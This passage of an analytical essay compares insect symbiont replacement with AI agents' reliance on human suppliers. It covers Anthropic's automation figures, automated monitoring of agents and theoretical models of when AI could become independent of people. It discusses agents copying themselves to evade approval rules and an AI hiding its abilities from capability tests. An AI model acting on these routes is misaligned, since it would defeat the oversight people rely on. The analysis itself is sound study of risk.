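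Šochová and colleagues suggest two reasons why *Sodalis* and *Arsenophonus* keep becoming symbionts of louse flies. The flies may accept only certain bacteria, or these two may be better than others at establishing themselves. Both genera have genes for injecting proteins into host cells, and some strains can grow outside an insect, which would help them survive a move between hosts. These bacteria may also encounter the flies more often than others do. Researchers could separate these explanations by exposing flies to equal numbers of several kinds of bacteria and comparing which ones persist and reach the young.

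A candidate symbiont can also come from another host. Szabó, Schulz and colleagues (2021), in *Evolutionarily recent dual obligatory symbiosis among adelgids*, sequenced *Vallotia* and *Profftia*, the two symbionts of larch adelgids. Their genes suggest that the two bacteria complement each other in making essential amino acids. A comparison of 108 proteins placed *Vallotia* among bacteria that live inside *Rhizopus* fungi, so its ancestors probably moved from a fungus to an insect.

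Old insect symbionts can hardly ever change hosts, but when the ancestor of *Vallotia* made this move, it probably still had abilities that a long-confined insect symbiont would have lost. *Vallotia*'s relatives in fungi spread with fungal spores and have evolved about as slowly as free-living bacteria. Since entering adelgids, *Vallotia* has lost many of the genes these relatives use to infect a host, so a second move would probably be harder.

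Parasitic fungi have also repeatedly become symbionts, replacing bacteria in cicadas and eared leafhoppers. Nishino and colleagues suggest that some groups of *Ophiocordyceps* may be especially suited to sap-feeding insects.

Populations of the same species can differ in how many candidate replacements they carry. In Australia, where the psyllid *Ctenarytaina eucalypti* is native, every specimen that Morrow and colleagues tested had two symbionts besides *Carsonella*. Those from Portugal, where the species is invasive, had only one. The insects that founded the Portuguese population may not have carried the other bacterium, or their descendants may have lost it. The Portuguese psyllids would therefore have one fewer candidate to replace their second symbiont if it failed.

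## Which human inputs do AI agents rely on, and which have already been replaced?

An insect is in less danger from a failing symbiont if something else can already do the symbiont's job. The same is true of AI agents and the human suppliers they rely on. AI agents are programs that use an AI model to plan and carry out tasks, for example by writing and running code. Their human suppliers are the people and organisations that provide what an agent needs to run, improve or be copied.

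AI has replaced a human input if the work now gets done without that input. If a person still has to contribute but gets more done with AI, the input has become more productive but hasn't been replaced. For example, an engineer who used to write code may now describe what she wants and check the result. AI has replaced her in typing the code, but she still chooses what to build.

| Input | What people still supply | What AI or other machines supply |
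|---|---|---|
| Training data | Original writing and specialist answers | Text and worked examples generated by models |
| Feedback | Criteria, tests and judgements on hard cases | Ratings by models, automatic checks |
| Software | Goals, some code, much of the review | Most new code at Anthropic, part of the review |
| Research | Choice of problems, supervision | Most of the steps in about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research and development |
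| Chips | Factory construction, process engineering, maintenance | Most handling and processing of silicon wafers |
| Electricity | Building, connecting and repairing plants and lines | Automatic control of supply |
| Data centres | Construction, installation, most repairs | Fault detection, some inspection |
| Money | Payments by customers and investors | Services that customers pay for |
| Legal permission | Contracts, licences, company decisions | Drafts of documents |

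The most detailed figures for software and research come from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. They are mostly self-reported, and Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, so it has a commercial interest in appearing productive.

### Training data and feedback

A language model first learns by predicting the next piece of text in a huge collection, most of it written by people. Developers then train it further with feedback on its answers. In the method that made chatbots useful, people compare pairs of answers to the same request. The developer uses their choices to train a second model, called the reward model, to score answers.

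Under a common formula, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(a − b)), where *a* and *b* are the reward model's scores for A and B. If A scores two points more than B, the probability is about 88%. The developer adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit people's choices as well as possible. The model can then score any number of new answers that nobody has read, so the developer needs relatively few human ratings.

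Developers can reduce the need for human ratings further by having a model compare answers using criteria people have written. For some tasks, they can use an automatic check, such as running a program's tests or comparing a mathematical answer with the known solution. Neither method requires a person to judge each answer, but someone still has to decide what counts as a good one.

An experiment in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* shows how much agents can do once people have made that decision. In April 2026, the company gave a group of Claude agents the open AI safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Their score was the share they closed of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of this gap in around a week. The agents closed 97% in 800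 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing.

The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result did not fully transfer to full-scale models, so a high score was not enough to show whether the method was useful in practice, and a further test was needed.

Anthropic has also automated much of the checking of what its agents do. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 agents were working on the company's main internal platform at any one time in August. An automatic monitor screened every action before it took effect and blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second system flagged around 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of these went to people. Staff could hardly have read that many transcripts themselves, so the automation partly replaces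 human checking and partly adds checking that would never have happened otherwise.

Automatic checks work best when an answer is clearly right or wrong. For tasks such as medical advice or legal drafting, developers still hire specialists to write good answers, grading criteria and difficult test questions. Anthropic bases its automation figures on records of work inside the company, so we can learn little from them about how much specialist data it buys from outside.

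Laboratories can also train on the output of a competitor's model. Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who broke its terms of service. According to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, these customers probably include other laboratories training on Claude's responses. Revenue was $33 billion in the first nine months of the year, so 5% to 7% would be about $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. An unknown part of that paid for training data. A laboratory that trains on Claude's answers needs fewer answers from people, although Claude learned from human writing.

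### Software

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. People probably wrote well under 20%, because Anthropic's count misses some lines that it couldn't trace to Claude, and other programs generated some of the remaining code automatically. According to Mint, the company's share prospectus puts Claude's portion at 90% for September.

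AI writes a much smaller share of code outside the leading laboratories. Fortune (2026) cites a January study in *Science* that found AI wrote about 29% of the Python functions that US programmers put on the code-sharing site GitHub. Shares were lower in other countries, which suggests that one company's figure is a poor guide to software in general.

People at Anthropic also may not be writing much less code than before, even though Claude's share has grown. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If 20% of this did not come from Claude, that part would be 1.6 times the engineer's entire 2024 output (0.2 × 8). According to the prospectus, the average engineer contributed 45 times as much in the third quarter as in 2024, and 10% of that would be 4.5 times the 2024 output.

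People probably don't write that much more code themselves, because the remainder includes automatically generated code. The figures of 8 and 45 may not be comparable either, since one describes a typical engineer and the other an average. But Claude's share could have reached 90% entirely through extra code, without replacing any code that people used to write.

Some of Claude's work certainly added to human work rather than replacing it. In April, it produced more than 800 fixes that made one type of error a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this, and Anthropic cites it as work that would not otherwise have happened. But Claude has replaced coding by some staff, and one employee reported having written no code for about five months.

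Code review is now partly automated as well. A Claude reviewer reads proposed changes before they can enter the codebase. Anthropic tested the reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier claude.ai incidents, leaving the rest to people or other tests. Human review has become a bottleneck because Claude produces code faster than staff can check it.

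### Research and its direction

Anthropic's prototype R&D Automation Index rates how much of its research AI does, using a scale from Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI progress. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no person involved. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic describes this level as AI "leading" the work.

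Mint reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, so besides the work it led, Claude collaborated under close direction in at least another 64%. None of the work Anthropic measured had reached AL5. By the company's own account, AI has taken over many steps in research but has not removed people from any measured area.

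The company derived these figures from Slack messages and other internal documents, so they may undercount work that leaves few written traces, such as a conversation in which two researchers drop a bad idea. They also cover only one company. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that Anthropic intends to keep publishing the figures, which should at least make changes over time easier to follow.

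Claude does best when someone else has set the goal. Anthropic tests each new Claude model by asking it to speed up the training code for a small AI model while ensuring the code still passes fixed checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Anthropic warns that the speedup depends on how inefficient the original code was, so we shouldn't expect a similar gain in real training.

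Choosing what to do next is a harder test. Anthropic found 129 moments when one of its researchers had chosen the wrong next step, then showed Claude models the work up to that point and asked them for the next step. Another Claude model, given the session's outcome, compared each suggestion with the researcher's choice. It rated the best November 2025 model's suggestion above the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time.

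In all of these cases, the researcher had made a poor choice. In 127 other cases, where the researcher's choice was strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. With rates of 64% for poor choices and 20% for strong ones, the judge would prefer Claude's suggestions more than half the time only if over two-thirds of the researcher's choices were poor. Experienced researchers presumably do better than that. The judge was also a Claude model, so it may have shared some of the other models' blind spots.

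Anthropic wants to automate much more of this work. In Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the core of the company's business plan is "closing the loop", which means having AI systems build their successors.

### How much faster is development?

A company could automate many research tasks without improving its models any faster. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 examining whether this was happening at Anthropic, reviewing unpublished data and interviewing about 15 employees. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best outside check on the company's claims so far.

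METR estimated that scores for Anthropic's models on the company's own index of benchmark results had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

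On METR's central figures, development became 1.9 times as fast, and AI accounts for 80% of the 0.9 increase, or about 0.7. AI alone would therefore have made development about 1.7 times as fast. This is a large effect, but it isn't a doubling, let alone one sustained over several years. The uncertainty is wide enough to allow a doubling or a much smaller effect.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other laboratories' models. *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (Infobae, 2026) adds that the benchmarks cover tasks that are easy to check, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Either could make the acceleration look larger than it is. On the other hand, the documentation for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 gave a lower figure,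 1.7, partly because it left out newer models that the company had not released.

Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, METR takes no payment for such work, but AI companies give it access to their models. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but wrote that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

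In informal polls, employees using the most capable internal model gave far higher figures for themselves, reporting that they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated this as very weak evidence. Even if the average were accurate, it would not mean that the company was developing models 12 times as fast.

People who do the remaining steps can stay essential after AI has taken over most of the others. Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, explains why. If AI makes a fraction *f* of the work *s* times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole process becomes 1/((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*) times as fast. For example, if AI makes 55% of the work 12 times as fast, the whole process becomes only about twice as fast. Even if that 55% took no time at all, the process would be only 2.2 times as fast, because the other 45% would take as long as before. That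 45% might be human review, or waiting for a training run to finish.

Some observers think the change is already more serious than Anthropic has acknowledged. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Mowshowitz argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a simple extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away. That extrapolation assumes AI will soon handle the choices people still make, and the tests of research judgement described above are weak evidence for this.

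### Chips, electricity, construction and repair

AI agents run on chips in data centres, and Anthropic has to buy much of this computing from other companies. Its prospectus lists $900.9 billion of long-term purchase commitments and leases, mostly for computing, with about half due by the end of 2030. The suppliers include Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, SpaceX, Advanced Micro Devices and Broadcom. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* cites a *New York Times* count of up to $807 billion, some of it conditional.

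These sums show that Anthropic depends on outside companies, but not how much human labour those companies use. Chip factories were highly automated long before AI agents existed. Machines move silicon wafers between steps and print circuits on them with little human handling. But engineers still install, adjust and repair those machines, and workers at other companies make the parts and chemicals. Chip design is mostly done on computers, so agents can take on more of it without advances in robotics.

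Automatic systems also balance much of the electricity grid from moment to moment, while people build power stations, connect new customers and repair lines after storms.

Building and repairing data centres still takes a lot of manual work. Construction crews put up the buildings, and electricians and pipefitters install the power and cooling. Software can detect a faulty server and move its work elsewhere, but a technician usually has to replace the broken part. Robots can do inspections and some repetitive building tasks, but repair is harder to automate because each fault can require different tools and movements, often in a cramped space.

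Automation can also reduce the labour needed for each data centre without reducing the total. If better machines halve the hours needed to build a megawatt of capacity, but companies build three times as many megawatts, total hours rise by 50%. To tell whether machines are replacing people, we would need to know how long a data centre, power station or chip factory could keep running with nobody on site or on call.

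Anthropic's automation index measures AI research and development, so the 26% does not cover this physical work. The company acknowledges that chip production, electricity grid expansion or the capacity of connections between machines could limit AI progress. It also expects robotics to advance quickly if AI systems become able to improve themselves. Even if this forecast is correct, people or existing machines would still have to build the first large generation of robots.

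### Money and legal permission

Anthropic pays for its computing with money from customers and investors. In the first half of 2026 it had revenue of $16.3 billion and spent $8.95 billion (55% of revenue) on computing and infrastructure. The Indian Express reports that more than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 in the year to September. Mowshowitz puts the total raised from investors at $141 billion, of which $131 billion remained.

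Claude already helps to earn Anthropic's revenue, because it does much of the work that customers pay for. In the 12 months before the filing, revenue per employee was $6.6 million, up from $1.4 million a year earlier. But this revenue belongs to Anthropic, and people at the company decide how much of it to spend on running or improving Claude.

People also hold the legal authority to make these decisions. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company is a public benefit corporation under Delaware law, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. After the share sale, one special share held by the founders' company will carry 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust will generally be able to elect and remove a majority of the directors. The company cannot sell the shares until its registration with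 the US Securities and Exchange Commission takes effect.

An AI model could draft such a filing, but drafting it would not give the model the authority to submit it, sign a computing contract or approve a training run. Anthropic's managers have used that authority to hold back AI development as well as to fund it. According to the prospectus, the company delayed training a powerful new model because of security concerns.

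## How far does the insect evidence carry over to AI agents and their human suppliers?

When Anthropic's managers delayed training a new model, they used an authority that no symbiont has over its host. The comparison between insects and AI agents is therefore imperfect, and what we can learn from it depends partly on which party we treat as the host. The research on cicadas, aphids and weevils does not cover AI, so matching the roles in those cases to AI agents and people is an inference, as are any conclusions based on it.

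### AI agents as hosts

In the more obvious mapping, AI agents correspond to the insects, human suppliers to the old symbionts, and other machines, including other AI systems, to the new ones.

| In insects | With AI agents as hosts | Weakness of the match |
|---|---|---|
| Host lineage | AI agents and the successive models that run them | People decide when to make the next model |
| Old symbiont | Human suppliers | People can live without AI |
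| What the symbiont provides | Data, code review, chips, repairs, money, permission | Permission counts only if people recognise it |
| Newcomer | Other machines | Most still need people to build and maintain them |
| Vertical transmission | A company keeps its staff and contracts from one model to the next | It can change them at any time |
| Genome reduction | People lose skills they no longer practise | People can learn them again |

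The distinction between needing a particular partner and needing the function it performs carries over well to AI agents. If a server breaks, a robot that can replace the faulty part is as good as a technician. Legal permission is different, because a licence has force only if people and their courts accept it. A machine could do the paperwork, but it could grant the licence only if people agreed to be bound by its decisions. AI agents therefore depend on humans in particular for legal permission, unless they can operate without it.

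The insect evidence carries over least well to the fate of the replaced partner. A replaced symbiont dies out in that host, but people lived without AI until recently and would not die just from losing their role as suppliers to AI agents. They could still lose income and influence.

### AI agents as symbionts

We can also reverse the roles. An AI model runs in data centres that people own, and people decide when to copy it, so it resembles a symbiont that cannot leave its host. Human organisations are the hosts, and rival models are the newcomers that could replace it.

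If the AI is the symbiont, replacement removes the AI. A company that switches models no longer depends on the old one, but it still needs a model to do the work. The old model falls out of use, though somebody could restart it if its files survive, whereas nobody can bring back the *Hodgkinia* that a cicada lineage has lost.

Comparing AI models to symbionts and people to hosts describes who is in control today better than the reverse comparison does. A symbiont reaches the next generation only through the host's eggs, and a model reaches new computers mainly because people put it there.

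AI models do not undergo anything like the genome reduction that traps an old symbiont in its host, since new models generally have more abilities than earlier ones. In that respect they are more like the free-living *Sodalis praecaptivus*. A model can run on any computer with enough memory and processing power, so it doesn't need one particular company. It would still need electricity and working chips, which people currently help to supply.

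The confinement of old insect symbionts is weak evidence that AI will stay confined. Population bottlenecks and isolation led to the symbionts' confinement, and neither has a clear equivalent in AI development. Developers can keep old copies of a model, combine methods from different models and undo a harmful change.

The reverse mapping, with people as the host and AI as the symbiont, is more useful as a reminder that people can become dependent too. A company that hands work to AI and lets its specialists go is adapting to AI as a host adapts to its symbiont. It depends only on the function if it can choose among several models, but on a particular partner if its records and software work with just one. Either way, the company will find it harder to withhold power or hardware from AI, because doing so would also stop work that its own staff can no longer do.

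Both mappings can be true at once, since AI agents and humans can each need the other. The first mapping, with AI as the host, is the relevant one from here on because the question is whether AI agents could escape their human suppliers.

### Has AI replaced the human code reviewer?

To completely replace an insect's old symbiont, a new symbiont must persist, pass to the insect's offspring, outlast the old one and take over its role with a net benefit. We can apply the same conditions to code review at Anthropic, where a Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes.

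The AI reviewer meets the first condition as long as the company keeps running it. Transmission was a serious obstacle for bacteria in weevils, but it takes almost no effort with software, because a new team can use a copy of the same reviewer. It would be harder with a repair robot, since somebody would have to build another for each new site.

People still review code, and the AI reviewer has not taken over the whole role, since it missed most of the bugs in Anthropic's test on past changes. It is therefore a helper to human reviewers, like *Serratia* in an aphid that still has *Buchnera*.

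To show that AI had replaced human reviewers, the company would have to work without them long enough for missed errors to come to light, and then find that the software was no worse. A short period without reviewers would be poor evidence, because a company that removed them too early might still get by for a while on code that people had already checked. The grain beetles that lost their symbiont likewise survived for a while in easy laboratory conditions.

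Replacing human reviewers with AI can increase the need for people elsewhere, because an AI reviewer needs chips and electricity that people help to supply. The insects offer no good parallel, since a bacterium that enters a beetle lives on what the beetle provides.

### Nine inputs out of ten

If every input is essential, AI agents can automate most of their supply and still depend completely on the humans who provide the rest.

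Suppose that an AI operation needs ten inputs, and that its output is limited by whichever is scarcest. We can score each input from 0 to 1 according to how much of it machines could supply if all the people left. At first every score is 0, so output without humans is

min(0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) = 0.

Machines then take over nine inputs completely, but nobody has found a way to automate the tenth. Output without humans is now

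min(1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0) = 0.

The operation is no closer to running without people, even though they no longer have to supply nine-tenths of its inputs. A cicada would be in the same position if it had *Sulcia* but nothing to supply the two essential amino acids that *Sulcia* doesn't make.

If machines could supply a fifth of the tenth input, output without humans would rise from 0 to 0.2, and if they could supply all of it, output would rise to 1. Independence could therefore stay near zero for years while automation spread, then rise very quickly when machines took over the last input. Anyone tracking the average across inputs would have little warning.

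If inputs were perfect substitutes for one another, output would instead be their average, and replacing nine of ten would leave it at 0.9. Real inputs lie between these extremes. An AI developer that cannot get more specialist writing may manage with other data, but it cannot use data in place of electricity.

Stored supplies can also delay the collapse. If 10% of the working servers failed each year and nobody repaired them, 59% would still be running after five years and 35% after ten. That might be long enough to develop the missing machine. The operation could also remove the need itself, for example by installing enough spare servers to leave broken ones in place. This would resemble a weevil that no longer needs its symbiont because it has moved to richer food, although somebody would still have to make the spare servers.

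### Where the two cases differ

People and AI agents can plan, which makes replacement easier than the insect record suggests. Evolution has no foresight, so the benefits a harmful bacterium's descendants might one day provide cannot help it spread through a beetle population. A company, by contrast, can spend ten years paying for a repair robot that is worse than a technician and keep its technicians in the meantime.

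But planning works only for needs that somebody has noticed. Aphids need *Buchnera* for more than nutrients, and people probably also do things for AI agents that no list of inputs includes, such as noticing that a cooling pump sounds wrong. As long as people make the plans, they can also plan to keep themselves necessary.

AI development also allows much less trial and error than insect evolution did. Thousands of insect lineages evolved side by side, whereas AI has only a few leading companies, which share many suppliers. The failures are missing from the insect record, so it cannot show how likely a single attempt is to succeed.

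We cannot use insect rates to predict anything about AI because the timescales are too different. A cicada lineage with ten-year generations goes through a million generations in ten million years, while a developer that releases a model every three months produces 40 in a decade. Blind selection would have few generations to make AI independent, unless agents began to copy and alter themselves much faster. But deliberate design can change far more in one generation than a mutation can, so AI could still become independent quickly.

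A short shared history should make escape easier. AI agents have had far less time to develop hidden dependencies on people than aphids have had with *Buchnera*. A fast escape would also give people less time to notice and respond. Physical inputs limit how fast it could be, because chip factories and power lines take years to build however good the software becomes.

Human suppliers can strike, raise their prices, pass laws or stop a training run, whereas an insect's symbiont does not bargain. While AI agents need these suppliers, this power makes replacing them harder, but it also gives whoever runs the agents a reason to look for a supplier that cannot refuse. For example, a threatened strike by technicians might delay a data centre this year and speed up the purchase of robots for the next one. Refusal is therefore most likely to preserve dependence if people can also limit the alternatives.

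People have some power to slow their own replacement, because a repair robot exists only because people designed it and paid for it. *Buchnera* had no part in producing the fungus that replaced it in some aphids. People could decline to build such a robot, or build one that stops working without regular human approval. Either choice could make replacement far slower than technology would allow.

Human control over the newcomers can also speed up replacement. A cicada has to encounter a suitable fungus in the soil, but engineers can design a machine for the exact job a person now does. Each company may also gain by automating its own work, even if people as a whole lose bargaining power when every company does the same. That control therefore protects human suppliers only if enough of the newcomers' builders agree to hold back.

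### How much independence can a fair exchange survive?

People might do well even if AI could operate without them, provided that it operated much better with them. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, used a bargaining-theory model to work out how much better it would have to operate. The model treats all people as one party and all AI systems as the other, dividing a fixed stock of resources between them. In the simplest case, the AI gives people resources only in exchange for what they supply and does not care about their welfare.

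In the model, the AI's independence, θ, is the fraction of full productivity it would keep without human work. It ranges from 0, where the AI can produce nothing alone, to 1, where people add nothing. If people receive a share *x* of the resources, and that share is large enough to sustain their work, the AI's output is proportional to 1 − *x*. If the AI works alone and keeps all the resources, its output is proportional to θ. Giving people a share is therefore worthwhile only if 1 − *x* is greater than θ, so the most the AI would give them is 1 − θ.

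Mohseni measures human welfare as 1 − e^(−*sx*), where *x* is people's share of resources and *s* is the productivity of resources in human hands. Before AI, people had all the resources and *s* was 1, so their welfare was 1 − e^(−1), or about 0.63. With AI, they need a share of 1/*s* to reach the same level, since *sx* must again equal 1.

An exchange can leave both sides better off than they would be without each other only if

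θ < 1 − max(share that sustains human work, share that restores earlier human welfare).

Suppose AI makes resources four times as productive in human hands, and sustaining human work takes a share of 0.1. Restoring earlier welfare takes a share of 1/4. This is the larger of the two shares, so the limit on independence is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75.

| AI's independence | Most it would give people | What is possible |
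|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | Both gain if people receive between 25% and 50% |
| 0.7 | 30% | Both gain if people receive between 25% and 30% |
| 0.8 | 20% | The AI may still pay for human work, but people end up worse off than before AI |
| 0.95 | 5% | Paying enough to sustain human work is not worthwhile |

In the row for 0.8, the AI still gains from human work, but no share it would accept gives people as much as they had before AI. People may accept its terms anyway, because refusing would leave them with even less.

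The condition does not include the AI's raw capability. If the AI produces twice as much from every unit of resources, its output doubles both with and without people, so the comparison between the two stays the same. Capability matters here only if it also makes the AI more independent. Mohseni assumes that it does, but the example of the ten inputs shows that independence could increase very unevenly as capability grows.

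People can still get a bad deal below the limit. An AI with nearly all the bargaining power would give people only enough to keep them working, if a breakdown would leave them with even less. With a share of 0.1 and productivity of 4, human welfare would be about 0.33, roughly half its level before AI. In Mohseni's illustration where bargaining power and independence rise together, people fall below their earlier welfare when independence reaches about 0.34, well below the limit of about 0.67.

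Human suppliers have even less bargaining power if they can replace one another. If several identical groups can supply the same input, competition leaves each group no better off than it would be with no agreement, however badly the AI needs the input. An AI may depend completely on a function, such as human repair, without depending on any particular partner, such as one repair crew.

A group that alone controls something essential has a much stronger bargaining position. In one of Mohseni's computed examples, 5% of the population controls such an input and stays above its earlier welfare until independence reaches 0.92, even if the AI does not care about people. The other 95% need an AI that cares about them well before that. So humans could remain necessary without most people benefiting much from it.

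People may also have leverage through deterrence if they can make a breakdown harmful to the AI, for example by damaging something it needs. In the model, this can keep people better off than they were before, even when the AI does not need their work. But the harm must keep pace with what the AI can produce, and the arrangement is not a partnership, because the AI would be better off without people.

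People could also stop the transition while they still can. Mohseni shows that they will if they expect worse terms later, even when continuing could have benefited both sides. A promise of good terms might persuade them to continue, but a more powerful AI might not keep it. To judge when to stop, people would need to know how capable the AI was. If they would halt any highly capable system, such a system has a reason to hide its abilities, whether or not it means people well, so a capability test might miss the systems they wanted to stop.

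Once exchange no longer protects people, their remaining protection in the model is alignment, meaning how much weight the AI gives to human welfare. Mohseni finds that this weight must approach its maximum as the AI becomes more capable, but only if the AI's appetite for more resources keeps growing relative to what people need. An AI with a limited goal might be satisfied and still leave people plenty of resources.

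Mohseni argues that animals have kept their mitochondria for so long because they still need them, so mitochondria are not a counterexample to the claim that a powerful host will drop a weak partner. The single-celled organism *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondrion after acquiring another way to do the mitochondrion's essential work, and no other microbe took its place. This case shows that a host can lose a partner it no longer needs, but not how soon AI agents might stop needing people.

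### Selection and the need for human help

Dependence might also protect people if it made helpful AI systems spread faster than others. Samuel Butler suggested in 1863 that machines would need people and would therefore treat them kindly. Hendrycks (2023) raised the opposite worry early on, arguing in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that AI systems have a reason to return favours only while people can benefit them, and that competition will work against systems that rely heavily on people.

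Hendrycks compares a possible partnership between people and AI to the one between corals and the algae inside them, which give the coral up to 90% of the organic material they make. He doubts that people could offer advanced AI anything as valuable. If they can't, a partnership would need "artificial impositions", and he expects evolutionary forces to push against them.

A rule that a person must approve every new copy of an agent would impose dependence on humans. If some agents could copy themselves without approval, they would spread faster than agents that waited, and the rule would gradually cover a smaller part of the population. No insect study tests this directly, because aphids' dependence on *Buchnera* evolved and was not imposed by a rule. Nearly all aphids still have *Buchnera*, which suggests that even when dependence is a disadvantage, a variant that escapes it may not appear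 for selection to favor. The approval rule might therefore last if no workable agent could avoid it, but it probably would not if avoiding it were easy.

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models the conditions under which Butler could be right. In the model, AI lineages compete, and each consists of many copies with the same inherited policy. A copy can use all its resources to make more copies, or use a fraction *c* of them to help people. In each generation there is a probability *p* of a failure that hits every copy at once, such as a fault in shared software. People can then restore some copies, and they try to favour the helpful ones.

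In this model, helping people slows a lineage's growth in normal times but brings in more human help after a failure. If people restore only helpful copies and AI cannot restore itself, a lineage with no helpful copies dies out at the first failure. Selection then favours a mixture of helpful and selfish behaviour.

When people distinguish perfectly between the two kinds of copy and offer no other rewards, the share of helpful behaviour that selection favours is

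*p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)*R*,

where *R* is the AI's capacity to restore itself divided by the human capacity to restore it. If the formula gives a negative number, the share is zero. With a failure probability of 0.02 and a helping cost of 0.10, an AI that depends entirely on people ends up helping 20% of the time. If its own capacity is a tenth of the human one, the share falls to about 10%. It reaches zero when *R* is about 0.20.

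In this example, the incentive to help people disappears while they are still five times as good as AI at restoring it. An AI agent can therefore lose its reason to help people long before it stops needing them.

People also have to direct their help accurately. With the same numbers and an AI that cannot restore itself at all, people must restore helpful copies with a probability above about 86% and selfish copies with a probability below about 14%. If they are less accurate, selfish copies get enough help that being helpful is no longer worthwhile.

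Lo and Zhao describe several ways in which these conditions could fail. In one, selection switches abruptly from helping people to self-reliance if a lineage gets more protection from putting resources into its own restoration than from using the same resources to help people. This resembles an insect acquiring the genes to make a nutrient, except that the AI lineage has to put resources into its new ability.

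The incentive to help can also disappear without AI gaining any new ability. Suppose each AI copy's own capacity starts at 3% of the human capacity available to it, and the number of copies then grows sevenfold while total human capacity stays the same. Each copy now has a seventh as much human capacity available, so the ratio rises to 21%, and selection no longer favours helping.

The human side of the arrangement can also break down. Checking which AI systems have behaved well takes effort, but everyone may benefit from the better behaviour that results. People who leave the checking to others then do better than those who do it, so accurate checking can die out. A bacterium in an insect doesn't choose whom to help, although it can lose useful genes while its neighbours go on supplying the host.

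Complete dependence also gives people some protection. If AI cannot recover from failures without human help, an AI population that drives down human numbers also weakens its own ability to recover. The next failures then reduce the number of AI copies, which eases the harm to people. Lo and Zhao show that, under their assumptions, such an AI cannot drive the human population to zero. It could still do great damage, and in their simulation both populations repeatedly fall and recover.

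This protection can disappear if AI can grow on its own. In 52% of one set of 1,000 simulations, AI became helpful enough within ten human generations to sustain human growth. The simulations started from the same conditions and differed only in when failures occurred. The 52% figure depends on the chosen starting values and is not an estimate of our own chances.

Lo and Zhao describe their thresholds as theoretical conditions rather than forecasts, since many of the quantities are hard to estimate. Their model mostly assumes that AI behaviour adjusts immediately to whatever selection favours, and it leaves out the companies that choose which systems to build. Those companies currently choose partly based on what customers and managers want, which is closer to breeding farm animals than to natural selection. The model would become more relevant if AI systems began to spread without companies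 making these choices.

### Reasons to expect a lasting human role

Economists have long observed that automation creates work as well as removing it. Mohseni reports Acemoglu and Restrepo's argument that new tasks for people might keep appearing, in which case AI might never become fully independent. Mohseni accepts that his model cannot rule this out. Its results describe what happens at whatever level of independence AI reaches.

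When sharpshooters moved to a poorer sap, a newly acquired symbiont, *Baumannia*, met their new needs. This suggests, though only by analogy, caution about relying on new needs to preserve human work. AI development will probably create such needs, but they will preserve human work only if people can meet them better or more cheaply than machines can.

Noah Smith, an economics writer, makes a different argument, based on comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at every task. Suppose an AI can produce 100 reports or 10 inspections with an hour of computing, and a person can produce one of either with an hour of work. The AI gives up 10 reports for each inspection it does, while a person gives up only one. If the AI gives a person, say, five reports in exchange for an inspection, both gain.

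According to Mohseni, Smith recognises an exception if energy can be turned into more computing. If the energy and land that support a person for an hour could instead run an extra 15 minutes of computing, the AI could get 2.5 inspections instead of the person's one, so it would gain more from the person's resources than from their work. Comparative advantage shows that people add something, but it protects them only if what they add is worth more than the resources they need.

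Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein propose giving AI systems the right to own property and make contracts, so that AIs and people can both expect to benefit from repeated trade. Mohseni says they exclude the most capable systems, which might need nothing from people. He replies that legal rights support trade only while the AI gains more from continuing it than from breaking the agreement. This is a reasonable objection to relying on such rights indefinitely, but their proposal is still useful while both sides need each other, which could be a long time.

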